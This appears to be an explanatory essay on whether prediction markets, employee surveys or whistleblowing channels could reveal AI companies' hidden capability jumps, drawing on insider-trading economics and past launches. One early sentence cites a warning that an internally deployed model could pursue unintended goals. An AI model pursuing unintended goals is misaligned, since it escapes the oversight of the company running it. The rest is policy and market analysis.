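# Whether markets, surveys or anonymous channels can reveal secret capability jumps at AI companies

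## What AI company insiders know before the public does

A capability jump is a large rise in what an AI company's best model can do, compared with the best model the public knows of. The company's staff see it first, because they read test scores during training and often work with the finished model for weeks or months before anyone outside hears of it. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might give people who forecast or regulate AI progress an earlier sign. So might surveys of staff or anonymous reporting channels for employees. How well any of these could work depends first on what the staff know, how many of them know it, and how long they know it before everyone else.

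An insider is anyone who knows of a capability jump through work or a confidential relationship before it is public, including outside testers and business partners as well as employees. Circle size is the number of insiders. Lead time is the gap between an early signal, such as a sudden move in a market price, and the official announcement. A signal that arrives the evening before a launch has a lead time of a few hours and is of little use.

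A model can be dangerous before its public release. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while working inside the company. Companies also use their best models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that choices no outsider can examine therefore help determine what the public gets later and when.

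### Why companies hold strong models back

Internal deployment is when a company uses a model in its own work before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the practice, notes that sometimes the whole company can use the model and sometimes only a few teams or executives can.

Some of the delay is ordinary testing, but companies also have commercial reasons to wait. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and Apollo Research argues that a company able to automate part of their work gains most by doing so without its competitors knowing. Releasing a model also exposes it to distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the stronger one's answers. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest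 models internal for this reason and sell smaller ones distilled from them. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but the interviewees are close to the work.

Safety has recently become a stronger motive for withholding models. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people in and around the companies were debating whether to keep future models entirely internal. The public already knew there was a gap, because both companies had disclosed particular unreleased models, but it does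 not know how wide the gap is or which abilities it involves.

### How long past secrets lasted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's risks and tests. It released the model to the public about seven months later, in mid-March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). OpenAI spent those months testing the model, attacking it to find weaknesses and reworking it. It began recruiting outside experts to help in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, so some people outside the company knew about the model almost from the start. Even after the launch, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

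The next case lasted longer and involved more leaks. In November 2023 Reuters reported that, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, staff researchers had written to the board about a project named Q*. Hetzner (2023) reported in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that the system could solve grade-school mathematics problems, and that some staff took this as a sign of much more to come. By July 2024 the project had been renamed Strawberry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024). Two people described demonstrations in which the system answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could. Four others had heard OpenAI pitch a coming advance in reasoning. OpenAI released the model as o1 on 12 September 2024, as Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases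 o1 model with human-like reasoning*.

OpenAI released o1 about ten months after the first report of the project, and the work must have begun even earlier. Anyone who read the news knew the project's name within days of Altman's dismissal, but not how good the system was or how it worked. Inside OpenAI, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues cleared for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes this practice, called "information tenting", based on reporting by the Financial Times. Most OpenAI employees may have known little more about o1 than a careful newspaper reader did.

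Anthropic moved faster with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff first got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published its test results. Its *System Card* (2026) described the model as a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases. Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A few partners got it for defensive work, and government bodies and other outside groups had tested it before the results were published. By mid-June the public could use a closely related model, Fable 5, with added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

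Mythos, then, stopped being secret weeks before the public could use any comparable model. Similarly, OpenAI announced in 2025 that one of its models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not plan to release that model for months. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney treat this delay as part of a growing practice. For anyone trying to detect a capability jump, the secret ends with the announcement, which may come well before a release or without one.

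A later Anthropic model shows how hard it can be to tell whether there has been a jump at all. On 14 August 2026 the company disclosed an internal "Model 2", already in use by 15 July, that staff relied on heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Model 2 led by 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, about one month of normal progress. On a test of how far a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the best model then available to outside partners. Anthropic judged that Model 2 fell well short of the leap that Mythos Preview had made, but someone who had seen only the researcher test might reasonably have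 told a friend that the two leaps were comparable.

### What a job inside is worth

*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, tries to put one number on the insiders' advantage. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published it in May 2026. Buck, who drafted the piece, compares taking a job at a frontier company, one of the few building the most capable models, and seeing what its employees see with having a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He estimates that if he cared only about making AI go well, he would have no preference between the two when *n* was 2.5.

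He reached this figure by judging the importance of three areas of knowledge, without a formula for combining them. He thought insiders' most important advantage was in safety practice: how companies train a model's character, which problems keep recurring, and how managers react to them. Advance knowledge of capabilities came second, with GPT-4 and o1 as the main examples. He ranked algorithms and model designs last because models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones, which suggests that companies have few technical secrets of great value. Staff he asked informally gave a similar median figure, but he wrote that he would like somebody to run a proper survey.

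The 2.5-month figure is a guess, and Buck presents it as one. Buck often talks to company researchers and hears a lot of gossip, so someone without those contacts would gain more from working at a company. The figure also averages over everything useful to safety work, much of which is public anyway. A company could hide one very large jump for seven months while an employee's overall advantage stayed modest, so the figure is not much help in forecasting how long the next capability jump will stay hidden.

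Buck and Anders write in their post that employees learn mainly their own company's secrets. They hear rumours about competitors, sometimes good ones, but otherwise learn things when the public does. Companies also restrict information internally. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows. An Anthropic engineer who bets in a market or answers a survey about OpenAI's best model may therefore have little to add, and an OpenAI engineer outside the right project may not have much more.

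Insiders also get things wrong. ChatGPT's reception surprised people who had built it. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos with several major research contributions that did not hold up on closer inspection, according to the system card quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. An honest leak from those weeks would have overstated the capability jump.

Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while, since competition was pushing companies to release quickly and OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He thought this could reverse if AI began to speed up AI research. A company whose models helped it pull clearly ahead would be under less pressure to sell its best one, and the gap between its internal tools and public products would grow. There might also be less gossip, and each month of delay would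 hide more progress than a month does now. Model 2 and the unreleased models in Mills's article fit the second part of this forecast better than the first, although her sources cited difficulty with safety rather than a comfortable lead.

### Markets, surveys and anonymous channels

Prediction markets trade event contracts, each of which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a new flagship model by 31 March costs $0.05. A buyer can get 1,000 contracts for $50, and they pay $1,000 if the release comes in time. Whoever takes the other side puts up the remaining $0.95 per contract and collects the full dollar if it doesn't. Fees aside, an insider who is 90% sure of the release expects a payout of $0.90 per contract, for a profit of $0.85. Anyone who thinks the chance is above 5% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the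 price up, which is why people read the price as a rough probability. Outsiders can watch the price climb without the insider telling anyone anything, but they can't tell from the price whether the buyer knew something or was merely hopeful. The market also needs a resolution, an official decision on whether the event happened, which is much harder to reach for a secret than for a release.

A survey collects answers directly from staff and publishes the combined results. Respondents don't have to risk money, and the questions can be about capability itself, such as how much better the best internal model is than the best public one. Like a market, a survey is an aggregation mechanism, a procedure that turns what many people know into one public signal. Surveys work poorly when few employees know about a jump. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and 30 of them know. A random sample of 100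 would include one of them on average, and would have a 36% chance of including none. Even if the sample includes one who answers truthfully, the answers of 99 colleagues who have noticed nothing will outweigh that answer in any average.

An anonymous channel needs only one informed person. That person might tip off a journalist or use a protected channel, where the law or a promise shields people from retaliation for reporting to the company, a regulator or another body. A message can include details that a price can't, such as which test the model passed and who decided to keep quiet about it, but somebody has to judge whether the message is true. The sender's safety depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent the message. A group of 2,000 provides decent cover, but in a group of twelve an accurate message nearly identifies the sender. Companies' own reports on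 internal models are a separate source of information. Laws such as California's SB 53 require these reports, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses them.

### Three kinds of secret

Much of the disagreement about these tools comes from people having different secrets in mind. The simplest secret is a release date. The company plans to reveal it anyway, and on the day of release everyone can see whether a forecast was right. But outsiders can infer little about capability from a date alone, since minor updates have release dates too.

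A finished result, such as a mathematical proof, is more informative. A few people know about it before the company announces it, and experts can check it once it is out. If earlier models could not have produced it, news of the result is also news of a jump, as with the unreleased version of Claude behind the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The company normally wants to announce such a result, so here too the truth comes out before long.

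The public may never learn of a dangerous capability that a company does not mean to announce. Mythos's skill at breaking into software could have stayed secret if Anthropic had chosen not to publish. Staff may disagree about whether a capability exists, and the company's own tests may not settle it. Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. There can also be a case for secrecy, and METR, which favours more openness, grants that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft.

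## Three answers to the question and where they part

There are three main answers to how outsiders could learn of a hidden capability jump. Some people would let insiders trade and infer a jump from the market price. Sceptics reply that the price won't reveal a jump because the few people who know of it have too much to lose by betting. Others want someone to disclose the jump directly, either an employee who can speak safely or the company under a legal duty. Many of the best-known arguments come from wider debates about prediction markets and whistleblowing, and need some adjustment to fit an AI company with a secret model.

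### Letting insiders trade

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years. In an interview for the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he says that US regulators cared more about getting people to buy stocks than about accurate prices, so they barred company officials from trading their own firm's stock. He thinks the best-informed people should trade in prediction markets because those markets exist to produce accurate forecasts. "You want them trading," he said of insiders in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026). The law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) share his premise in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. They argue that a stock market raises money for companies even when its prices are inaccurate, while society gets nothing from an event contract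 except the information in its price. They would still punish traders who break a duty of confidence.

In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), Hanson explained why he prefers bets to questions. A few people know the most important facts about a firm, and they know what those facts are worth. If a manager asks them to fill in a form, they can lie, and it is hard to catch them. A bet makes lying expensive. People who know little also tend to stay away, or to lose money and leave. The market can be small, because it needs only enough trading to attract a few people with relevant knowledge. Hanson helped develop the market scoring rule, an automated market maker that always quotes a price and has a maximum loss that its sponsor sets in advance. An insider could trade with it even when nobody else was in the market.

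An insider can make money in a market only if someone else loses it. Informed traders know something relevant that the price does not yet reflect, while noise traders' orders carry no private information. Hanson calls the first group wolves and the second sheep. More sheep attract more wolves, whose information pushes the price towards the truth. He counts manipulators as sheep because they also trade for reasons other than knowledge. By that logic, a company that sold contracts to hide its progress would be handing money to any employee willing to take the other side. Where there are too few sheep, Hanson proposes that the people who want an answer subsidise the market. At present the traders pay for the markets, so the platforms mostly offer what traders enjoy betting on.

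Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, used to make a similar case in public. In 2025 he told Axios that he liked how Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. When a *60 Minutes* interviewer suggested that such markets rely on inside information, he agreed. He said it was good that people bring an edge to the market, and that the platform had to be strict about where it drew the line. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* reproduces the exchange. Both big platforms now have rules against insiders.

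Hanson thinks organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets and outsiders may try to uncover them, as journalists do. He argues that any new restriction should be consistent, so a law that forbids officials to trade because a trade might reveal a secret should also forbid them to talk to reporters. On this view, an AI researcher who bets on an unannounced model has done much the same as one who calls a newspaper. But AI companies have confidentiality contracts, which Hanson accepts. His middle position would therefore spare the researcher some legal trouble but would not protect their job.

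The LessWrong post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* applies the idea to AI companies. It suggests that prediction markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is going on inside the labs, because they pool public information and draw out what insiders know. If so, people who care about this could subsidise the most important markets. The post offers Joe Biden's replacement as a candidate in 2024 as an example of market prices influencing a large political decision. It also warns that markets could leak dangerous information, lead staff to behave worse because they expect leaks, or make people inside the labs even richer. It adds that it is unclear how to interpret a price when some traders think that AI may kill everyone or take their property before the bet pays.

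Another LessWrong post, *Proposal*, suggested raising $55,000 for the subsidy, enough to pay $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months. Polymarket already pays traders to keep competitive offers open, which makes it easier for others to trade, but it paid little on AI questions. One market, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, paid traders $5 a day. The argument is that skilled traders ignore markets where they can't bet much, and would start doing research if they could. The proposer, who trades on Polymarket, disclosed that he would benefit. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* suggests asking AI companies, large technology firms and donors to fund markets, but on AI's effects rather than the companies' secrets.

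### Why the price might not move

Sceptics can accept nearly all of Hanson's theory and still doubt that anyone who knows of a capability jump will bet on it. Macey and Enriques give several reasons why insider trading should be uncommon on prediction markets. Corporate insiders regularly learn about earnings and deals, but most people with inside knowledge of an event have only one chance to trade on it and have never used a prediction market. Few people offer to trade at any given price, which limits the profit. A new account that makes a large bet on an obscure contract stands out. The worst penalties, such as dismissal or prosecution, come from outside the market. They were writing about soldiers, campaign aides and television producers as much as technology staff, but their description fits an AI researcher well.

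A secret capability jump is harder to reveal when few people know about it, and companies can tighten their internal restrictions further as the stakes rise. Hanson noted in 2007 that managers often find it easier to learn what a competitor is doing than what another division of their own firm is doing. The people with access tend to be senior, so they usually hold more shares and would be easier to identify as the source of a leak, while junior engineers with less to lose probably don't know about the jump.

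Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested shares to be free to criticise the company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. A hypothetical colleague with as much at stake might make $10,000 by betting in a thin market. If the colleague would lose the shares when the company found out, about a 1-in-200 chance of discovery would cancel the expected profit. A larger subsidy would raise the profit, but a larger bet would also be easier to notice.

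The company also controls whether the secret ever comes out. An insider who knows that management has a very strong model and plans to keep it internal should bet *against* a public release. The price of the release contract would then fall while the hidden gap grew, and an outsider might conclude that progress had slowed.

Even if insiders came, other traders might leave. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* argues that insiders make prices accurate but profit at the expense of ordinary traders, who will go elsewhere once they think the market is rigged. Large professional firms have the same worry. Semafor reported in May 2026 that Citadel Securities, which makes money by standing ready to buy and sell, was interested in prediction markets but would stay out if it expected to trade against insiders. Hanson accepts fewer traders in exchange for better prices,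 provided that somebody subsidises the market. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* agrees that markets on specialised questions need subsidies, but concludes that other ways of gathering information are usually better because the subsidies would cost so much.

### Asking for the fact itself

People who favour direct disclosure think this is too elaborate a way to learn something an employee could say in one sentence. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could disclose this information, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower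 law helps little because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and building a very capable model is legal.

The signatories asked companies to make four promises. Companies would not forbid or punish criticism about risks. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. They would let staff raise concerns openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. This last promise is much narrower than a general right to leak, and the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should try it first.

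Supporters also point to other industries. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits 16.5%. LawAI, which studies law and AI, notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. So a government can pay insiders for information without running a market. But fraud is a crime with victims and documents, so these figures may not apply to a capability that breaks no law.

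Other proposals put the duty on the company. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with him about California's vetoed AI safety bill, made one in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They proposed that the public be told when a company first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The company would not have to explain how it got there, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company. They feared that someone could otherwise build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret. Congress has since taken up related ideas. A House bill of June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford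 counted three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, gives a practical reason to prefer direct access. METR had spent months questioning AI companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of their systems. It had to justify each question in advance, and company lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. The staff member would prefer outsiders to see nearly everything that the companies' researchers see, but expects a weaker system of outside audits in practice. A market price has the same weakness as METR's questionnaire, to a greater degree, because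 someone has to think of the question before anyone can bet on it, and the answer is a single number.

Disclosure also has a weakness, because a company that reports capabilities by its own definition can decide that a borderline jump doesn't count. Anthropic's uncertainty over Model 2 shows that such cases arise even without bad faith. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, cites recent firings at OpenAI to argue that companies should not police themselves. Many supporters therefore want both a duty on the company to disclose and protection for staff who think it has broken that duty.

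### What is common ground

Hardly anyone disputes that release dates leak. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, and that a data firm had flagged suspicious bets on the launch dates of GPT-5 and OpenAI's video generator, Sora. For Hanson's side, these bets show that markets can reveal company secrets. Sceptics can call launch dates an easy case, because many people know them shortly beforehand and a bet on them pays out quickly.

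None of these proposals would make everything public. Hanson would allow confidentiality contracts, the open letter would protect trade secrets, and even the METR post would keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret.

One legal compromise between the camps would make the legality of a bet depend on how the trader got the information. Three professors of business law argue for this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026). They defend a man who timed rehearsals of the national anthem outside the Super Bowl stadium and then bet on its length, but they would forbid an employee to profit from confidential knowledge of an unreleased product. Their rule would let an outsider bet on a clever guess about an AI company's progress but exclude an employee who had seen the test scores. This makes the compromise less useful than it looks, because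 when a secret is well kept, that employee may be the only trader with useful information.

### What divides them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, including how far a cautious insider's trades would move a price. Hanson's argument requires only a few informed people, and in a thin market even a small order can move the price substantially. But if an insider bets little enough to escape notice, the effect on the price may also be indistinguishable from ordinary trading.

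A contract about a hidden model needs an outcome to pay out on, and there may never be one that the market can check. Macey and Enriques would also bar exchanges from listing contracts on narrow outcomes that a participant can control, which could rule out many bets on a single company's decisions.

The two sides read past cases differently. Hanson says that about half of the stock-price response to a company announcement comes before it, and that insider trading accounts for half of that early movement. A sceptic would want to see a price tied to an AI *capability*, rather than to a launch, move well before the company announced it.

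If observers can pick out insiders' trades and learn from them, so can the insiders' employers. Macey and Enriques even say that a conspicuous bet from a new account is itself the disclosure. The easier such bets are to spot, the more an insider's personal risk matters, and the camps disagree about how much risk the law should add to what an employment contract already imposes.

A market also has to work better than the alternatives. Hanson distrusts questionnaires because people can lie on them without penalty. Supporters of protected reporting would rather have one employee's account than any market price. Tech Policy Press notes, however, that the reporting bills now before Congress help only after someone has spoken.

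The last dispute is partly about values. Ball and Kokotajlo believe that a public kept uninformed will pass bad laws or fail to act when it should. A reader of the LessWrong funding proposal asked why better forecasts would serve humanity's long-term interests rather than the interests of whoever has the most pressing short-term use for them. An early warning of a capability jump would reach not only regulators but also rival companies and anyone thinking of stealing the model.

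## How far one insider's trades move a price

In a handful of papers between 1980 and 1992, economists modeled how prices behave when some traders know more than others, mostly with company shares and commodities in mind. Their models give rough estimates of how much of a capability jump would show up in a price, how quickly, and how many people would have to trade.

### Why anyone takes the other side

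In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that under certain conditions nobody should bet against someone who may know more. Their no-trade theorem assumes that traders have already made every exchange that suits both sides, such as insuring one another against bad harvests. It also assumes that none of them enjoys risk for its own sake and that all agree on what a given piece of evidence would mean. If some then receive private information, the only reason left to trade is the hope of a winning bet, and another person's eagerness to take the other side is a sign that the bet is a bad one. Once everyone reasons this way, and knows that everyone else does, nobody strictly prefers any trade to doing nothing.

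In the paper's example, two people consider a one-dollar bet, and each has a private clue that suggests they have a two-in-three chance of winning. If they go by their own clues alone, both accept. But each would have refused on certain other clues, so a careful bettor works out which clues the other's acceptance rules out. Once both have done this, they both still accept only if the chances are exactly even, and anyone who dislikes risk at all would refuse that bet.

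Suppose someone offers to buy 1,000 contracts at 5 cents each that pay out if an AI company announces a far stronger model this quarter. A potential seller should wonder why the buyer wants them. If all sellers were careful enough, an engineer who had seen the test scores would find nobody to trade with. The price could still rise, because sellers might raise their quotes in response to the offer. Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can in principle reflect all private information without any trade. But then the engineer would earn nothing and have no reason to make the offer.

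Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* argues that prices can't fully reveal information that traders must pay to learn. If the price already revealed it, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would pay, and the price would have nothing to reveal. But if nobody paid, the first person to do so could make a profit. In their model, the market reaches equilibrium only if something besides information also moves the price, so that other traders can't infer the truth from it exactly. Informed traders then earn just enough from trading to cover the cost of their information.

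AI company staff learn of a capability jump through their work, so they don't have to pay for the information, but they risk their jobs and perhaps prosecution if they bet on it. This risk has the same effect as a higher information cost in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, which means fewer informed traders and a less informative price. In that model, adding noise to the market makes informed trading more profitable, so more people pay for the information and the price ends up as informative as before. That doesn't happen with a company secret, because outsiders can't pay to see an internal test score.

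The no-trade result doesn't hold in real markets because of noise traders, who bet for fun, out of loyalty, or because they overrate their own judgement. Their orders also make an insider harder to notice.

### What one order reveals

An insider often trades with a market maker, a trader or firm that stands ready to buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a higher one (the ask). In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out how a market maker should set those prices when some customers know more. The market maker treats each order as evidence about the asset's value and updates the price after every one.

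Suppose a contract on a secret capability jump trades at 5 cents, or odds of 1 to 19. Of every 100 orders, 2 come from insiders and the other 98 split evenly between buying and selling. If the jump is real, the insiders buy, and 51 of the 100 orders are purchases. If it isn't, they sell, and 49 are purchases. A purchase is therefore 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, times as likely when the jump is real, so the market maker multiplies the odds by that number after each purchase. One purchase raises the price from 5 cents to about 5.2. A sale reverses the effect of a purchase, so the price reaches 50 cents after about 74 more purchases than sales.

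If insiders place a share *a* of the orders, each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*). With 20% of orders from insiders, the multiplier is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, and about seven net purchases are enough. The seventh takes the price to 47 cents and an eighth takes it to 57.

Building up such an excess takes many more orders than the excess itself, because the other traders buy and sell at random. When insiders place 2% of orders, purchases outnumber sales by two in every 100, so an excess of 74 takes about 3,700 orders on average. When insiders place 20%, a smaller excess is enough, and it takes about 40 orders. Glosten and Milgrom give the general rule that halving a small insider share roughly quadruples the number of trades needed.

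In a market with 50 orders a day, one insider who placed one order every day would make up the 2%. The price would take about two and a half months to reach 50 cents, longer than Anthropic's staff had Mythos to themselves. Chance would also affect the price almost as much as the insider, because random trading typically produces an imbalance of about 60 orders over the 3,700 placed in that time.

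These figures assume that the market maker knows what share of orders comes from insiders. But outsiders don't know whether an AI company has a secret, let alone how many of its staff are betting on it. A market maker who assumed 2% when the true share was 20% would take about 370 orders, rather than 40, to raise the price to 50 cents.

A higher share of insiders makes each order more informative but trading more expensive for everyone else. At 2%, the market maker in this example would buy at 4.8 cents and sell at 5.2. At 20%, it would buy at 3.4 cents and sell at 7.3, though the contract would seem to ordinary bettors to be worth 5. If those bettors buy less as the price rises, the market maker has fewer of them to recover its losses from and must widen the gap between its prices again. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, no selling price lets the market maker break even once insiders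 make up 30% of traders. That example assumes that demand falls steadily as the price rises and that no uninformed buyer pays more than twice what the asset seems to be worth. Under the same assumptions, no selling price works for a 5-cent contract once insiders place about 12% of orders. The fast result at 20% is therefore possible only if ordinary bettors hardly care what they pay.

A market that closes this way stays closed until the news comes out through another source, because the insiders can't reveal anything by trading.

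### Slow trading alone, fast trading together

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, customers trade one unit at a time. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle 1985) instead lets a single insider choose how much to buy. The insider and the noise traders submit their orders together, and the market makers see only the total. They raise the price in proportion to net buying, and economists call the increase per contract Kyle's lambda.

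The insider wants to buy many contracts, but each extra one raises the price the insider pays for all of them. If the true value is *g* above the current price and each contract adds λ to the price, buying *x* contracts earns (*g* − λ*x*) × *x*. Profit is highest when *x* = *g*/(2λ), which raises the price by *g*/2. A lone insider with one chance to trade therefore closes, on average, half the gap between the price and the true value.

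The market makers know that an insider behaves like this and set λ so that the price is right on average. The result is

λ = σ_v / (2σ_u)

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the contract's value as the public sees it, and so measures how large a typical surprise would be, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. Trading removes half of the market's uncertainty, measured as variance.

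Suppose a typical surprise is worth 20 cents and the noise traders' net orders typically amount to 10,000 contracts in either direction. Each net purchase of 1,000 contracts then raises the price by 1 cent. An insider who knows that the contract is worth 20 cents more than its price buys 10,000, moves the price by 10 cents and expects to make $1,000. If there were twice as much noise trading, the insider would buy 20,000 contracts and expect to make $2,000, but the price would still move by 10 cents. (Kyle assumes values that follow a bell curve, so the numbers fit a contract that pays $1 or nothing only roughly.)

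In the model, if *N* insiders know the same thing and trade at the same moment, each ignores how their own buying reduces the others' profits. Together they therefore buy more than a single insider would, and the share of uncertainty they remove rises to *N*/(*N* + 1). The results below use the same 20 cents and 10,000 contracts.

| Insiders trading | Share of uncertainty removed | Average profit for each |
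|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $471 |
| 5 | 83% | $149 |
| 30 | 97% | $12 |

The table shows that when five insiders trade, the price reveals most of what they know. But an insider who expects 29 colleagues to place the same bet would be risking their job for a profit that would only buy lunch.

Kyle finds that a lone insider who can trade many times before the truth comes out does best by buying a little at a time. If trading is continuous, information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reflects all of it by the end. If a secret were due to last ten months, the price would still be missing half the information after five. The insider earns twice as much as in a single round of trading.

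The price in Kyle's model also looks like a random walk to everyone except the insider, because noise traders cause nearly all of the day-to-day movement. A regulator watching for a sudden jump would see nothing odd, and no single day's trading would reveal the insider. The *level* of the price would still be informative, because it would be right on average and would drift towards the truth.

*Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) showed that insiders do not trade this patiently when they have rivals. When several traders have the same information, each knows that another may take the profit first, so they trade aggressively and reveal most of the information very quickly. As the time between rounds of trading shrinks to zero, they reveal all of it immediately. Members of a project team who saw the same test result would trade this way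 if they expected one another to bet. If each thought that nobody else would bet, they would trade like Kyle's lone insider.

All of these insiders have plenty of money and don't mind risk. Kyle notes that his result about noise trading would fail for an insider who minded risk. An engineer who will stake at most $2,000 can't double the bet when the market gets busier, so the extra noise trading would hide the bet's effect on the price.

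*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) offers some evidence on what happens when traders can't bet much. It compares forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election by Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better. Four market-based forecasters without betting caps scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. But this was a single national race, so a forecaster could score well just by leaning further towards Donald Trump. The paper's figures for 24 races for the House of Representatives bear more directly on AI contracts. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, opened markets on those races six days before the vote, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. They scored 0.241, worse than the 0.192 scored by a model based on polls.

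### What a sponsor can buy

Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) explains that his market scoring rule works as a simple payment from a sponsor for good forecasts when few people trade. His *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) develops the logarithmic version, in which the sponsor sets the depth of the market with one number, *b*. Raising the probability from *p* to *q* costs a trader *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). If the event happens, the trader's profit is *b* × ln(*q*/*p*).

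With *b* at $10,000 and an opening price of 5%, an insider can move the price to 50% by paying about $6,400 for some 29,400 contracts. If the event happens, the contracts pay out about $29,400, for a profit of about $23,000. The sponsor can lose at most about $30,000 if the event happens and about $500 if it doesn't, however far traders move the price. If 5% was a fair estimate, the sponsor's average loss is at most about $2,000 per question, which is cheap for a foundation or a government office.

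A smaller stake of about $540 moves the price from 5% to 10% and earns the trader about $6,900 if they are right.

The insider's price may not last, though. A sceptic who still believes the true chance is 5% can expect to make about $4,900 by selling the price back down from 50%. If the insider has no money left, the price returns to where it started, with only a spike on the chart. The no-trade argument applies to the sceptic too, who ought to ask why anyone would pay $6,400 to make that bet. But an overconfident fan or a rival company that wants to cause alarm could also explain the spike, and $6,400 isn't much for a company to spend.

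The sponsor can pay the insider more by making the market deeper, but the insider then needs more money to move the price. With *b* at $100,000, the profit from moving the price to 50% rises to about $230,000 and the cost to about $64,000. The $6,400 that previously moved the price to 50% now moves it only to 11%. Both sums look small beside the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo put at risk. Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, match traders' orders with one another instead of using this rule, so a sponsor would have to set up a separate market or persuade a platform to run one.

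### What circle size changes

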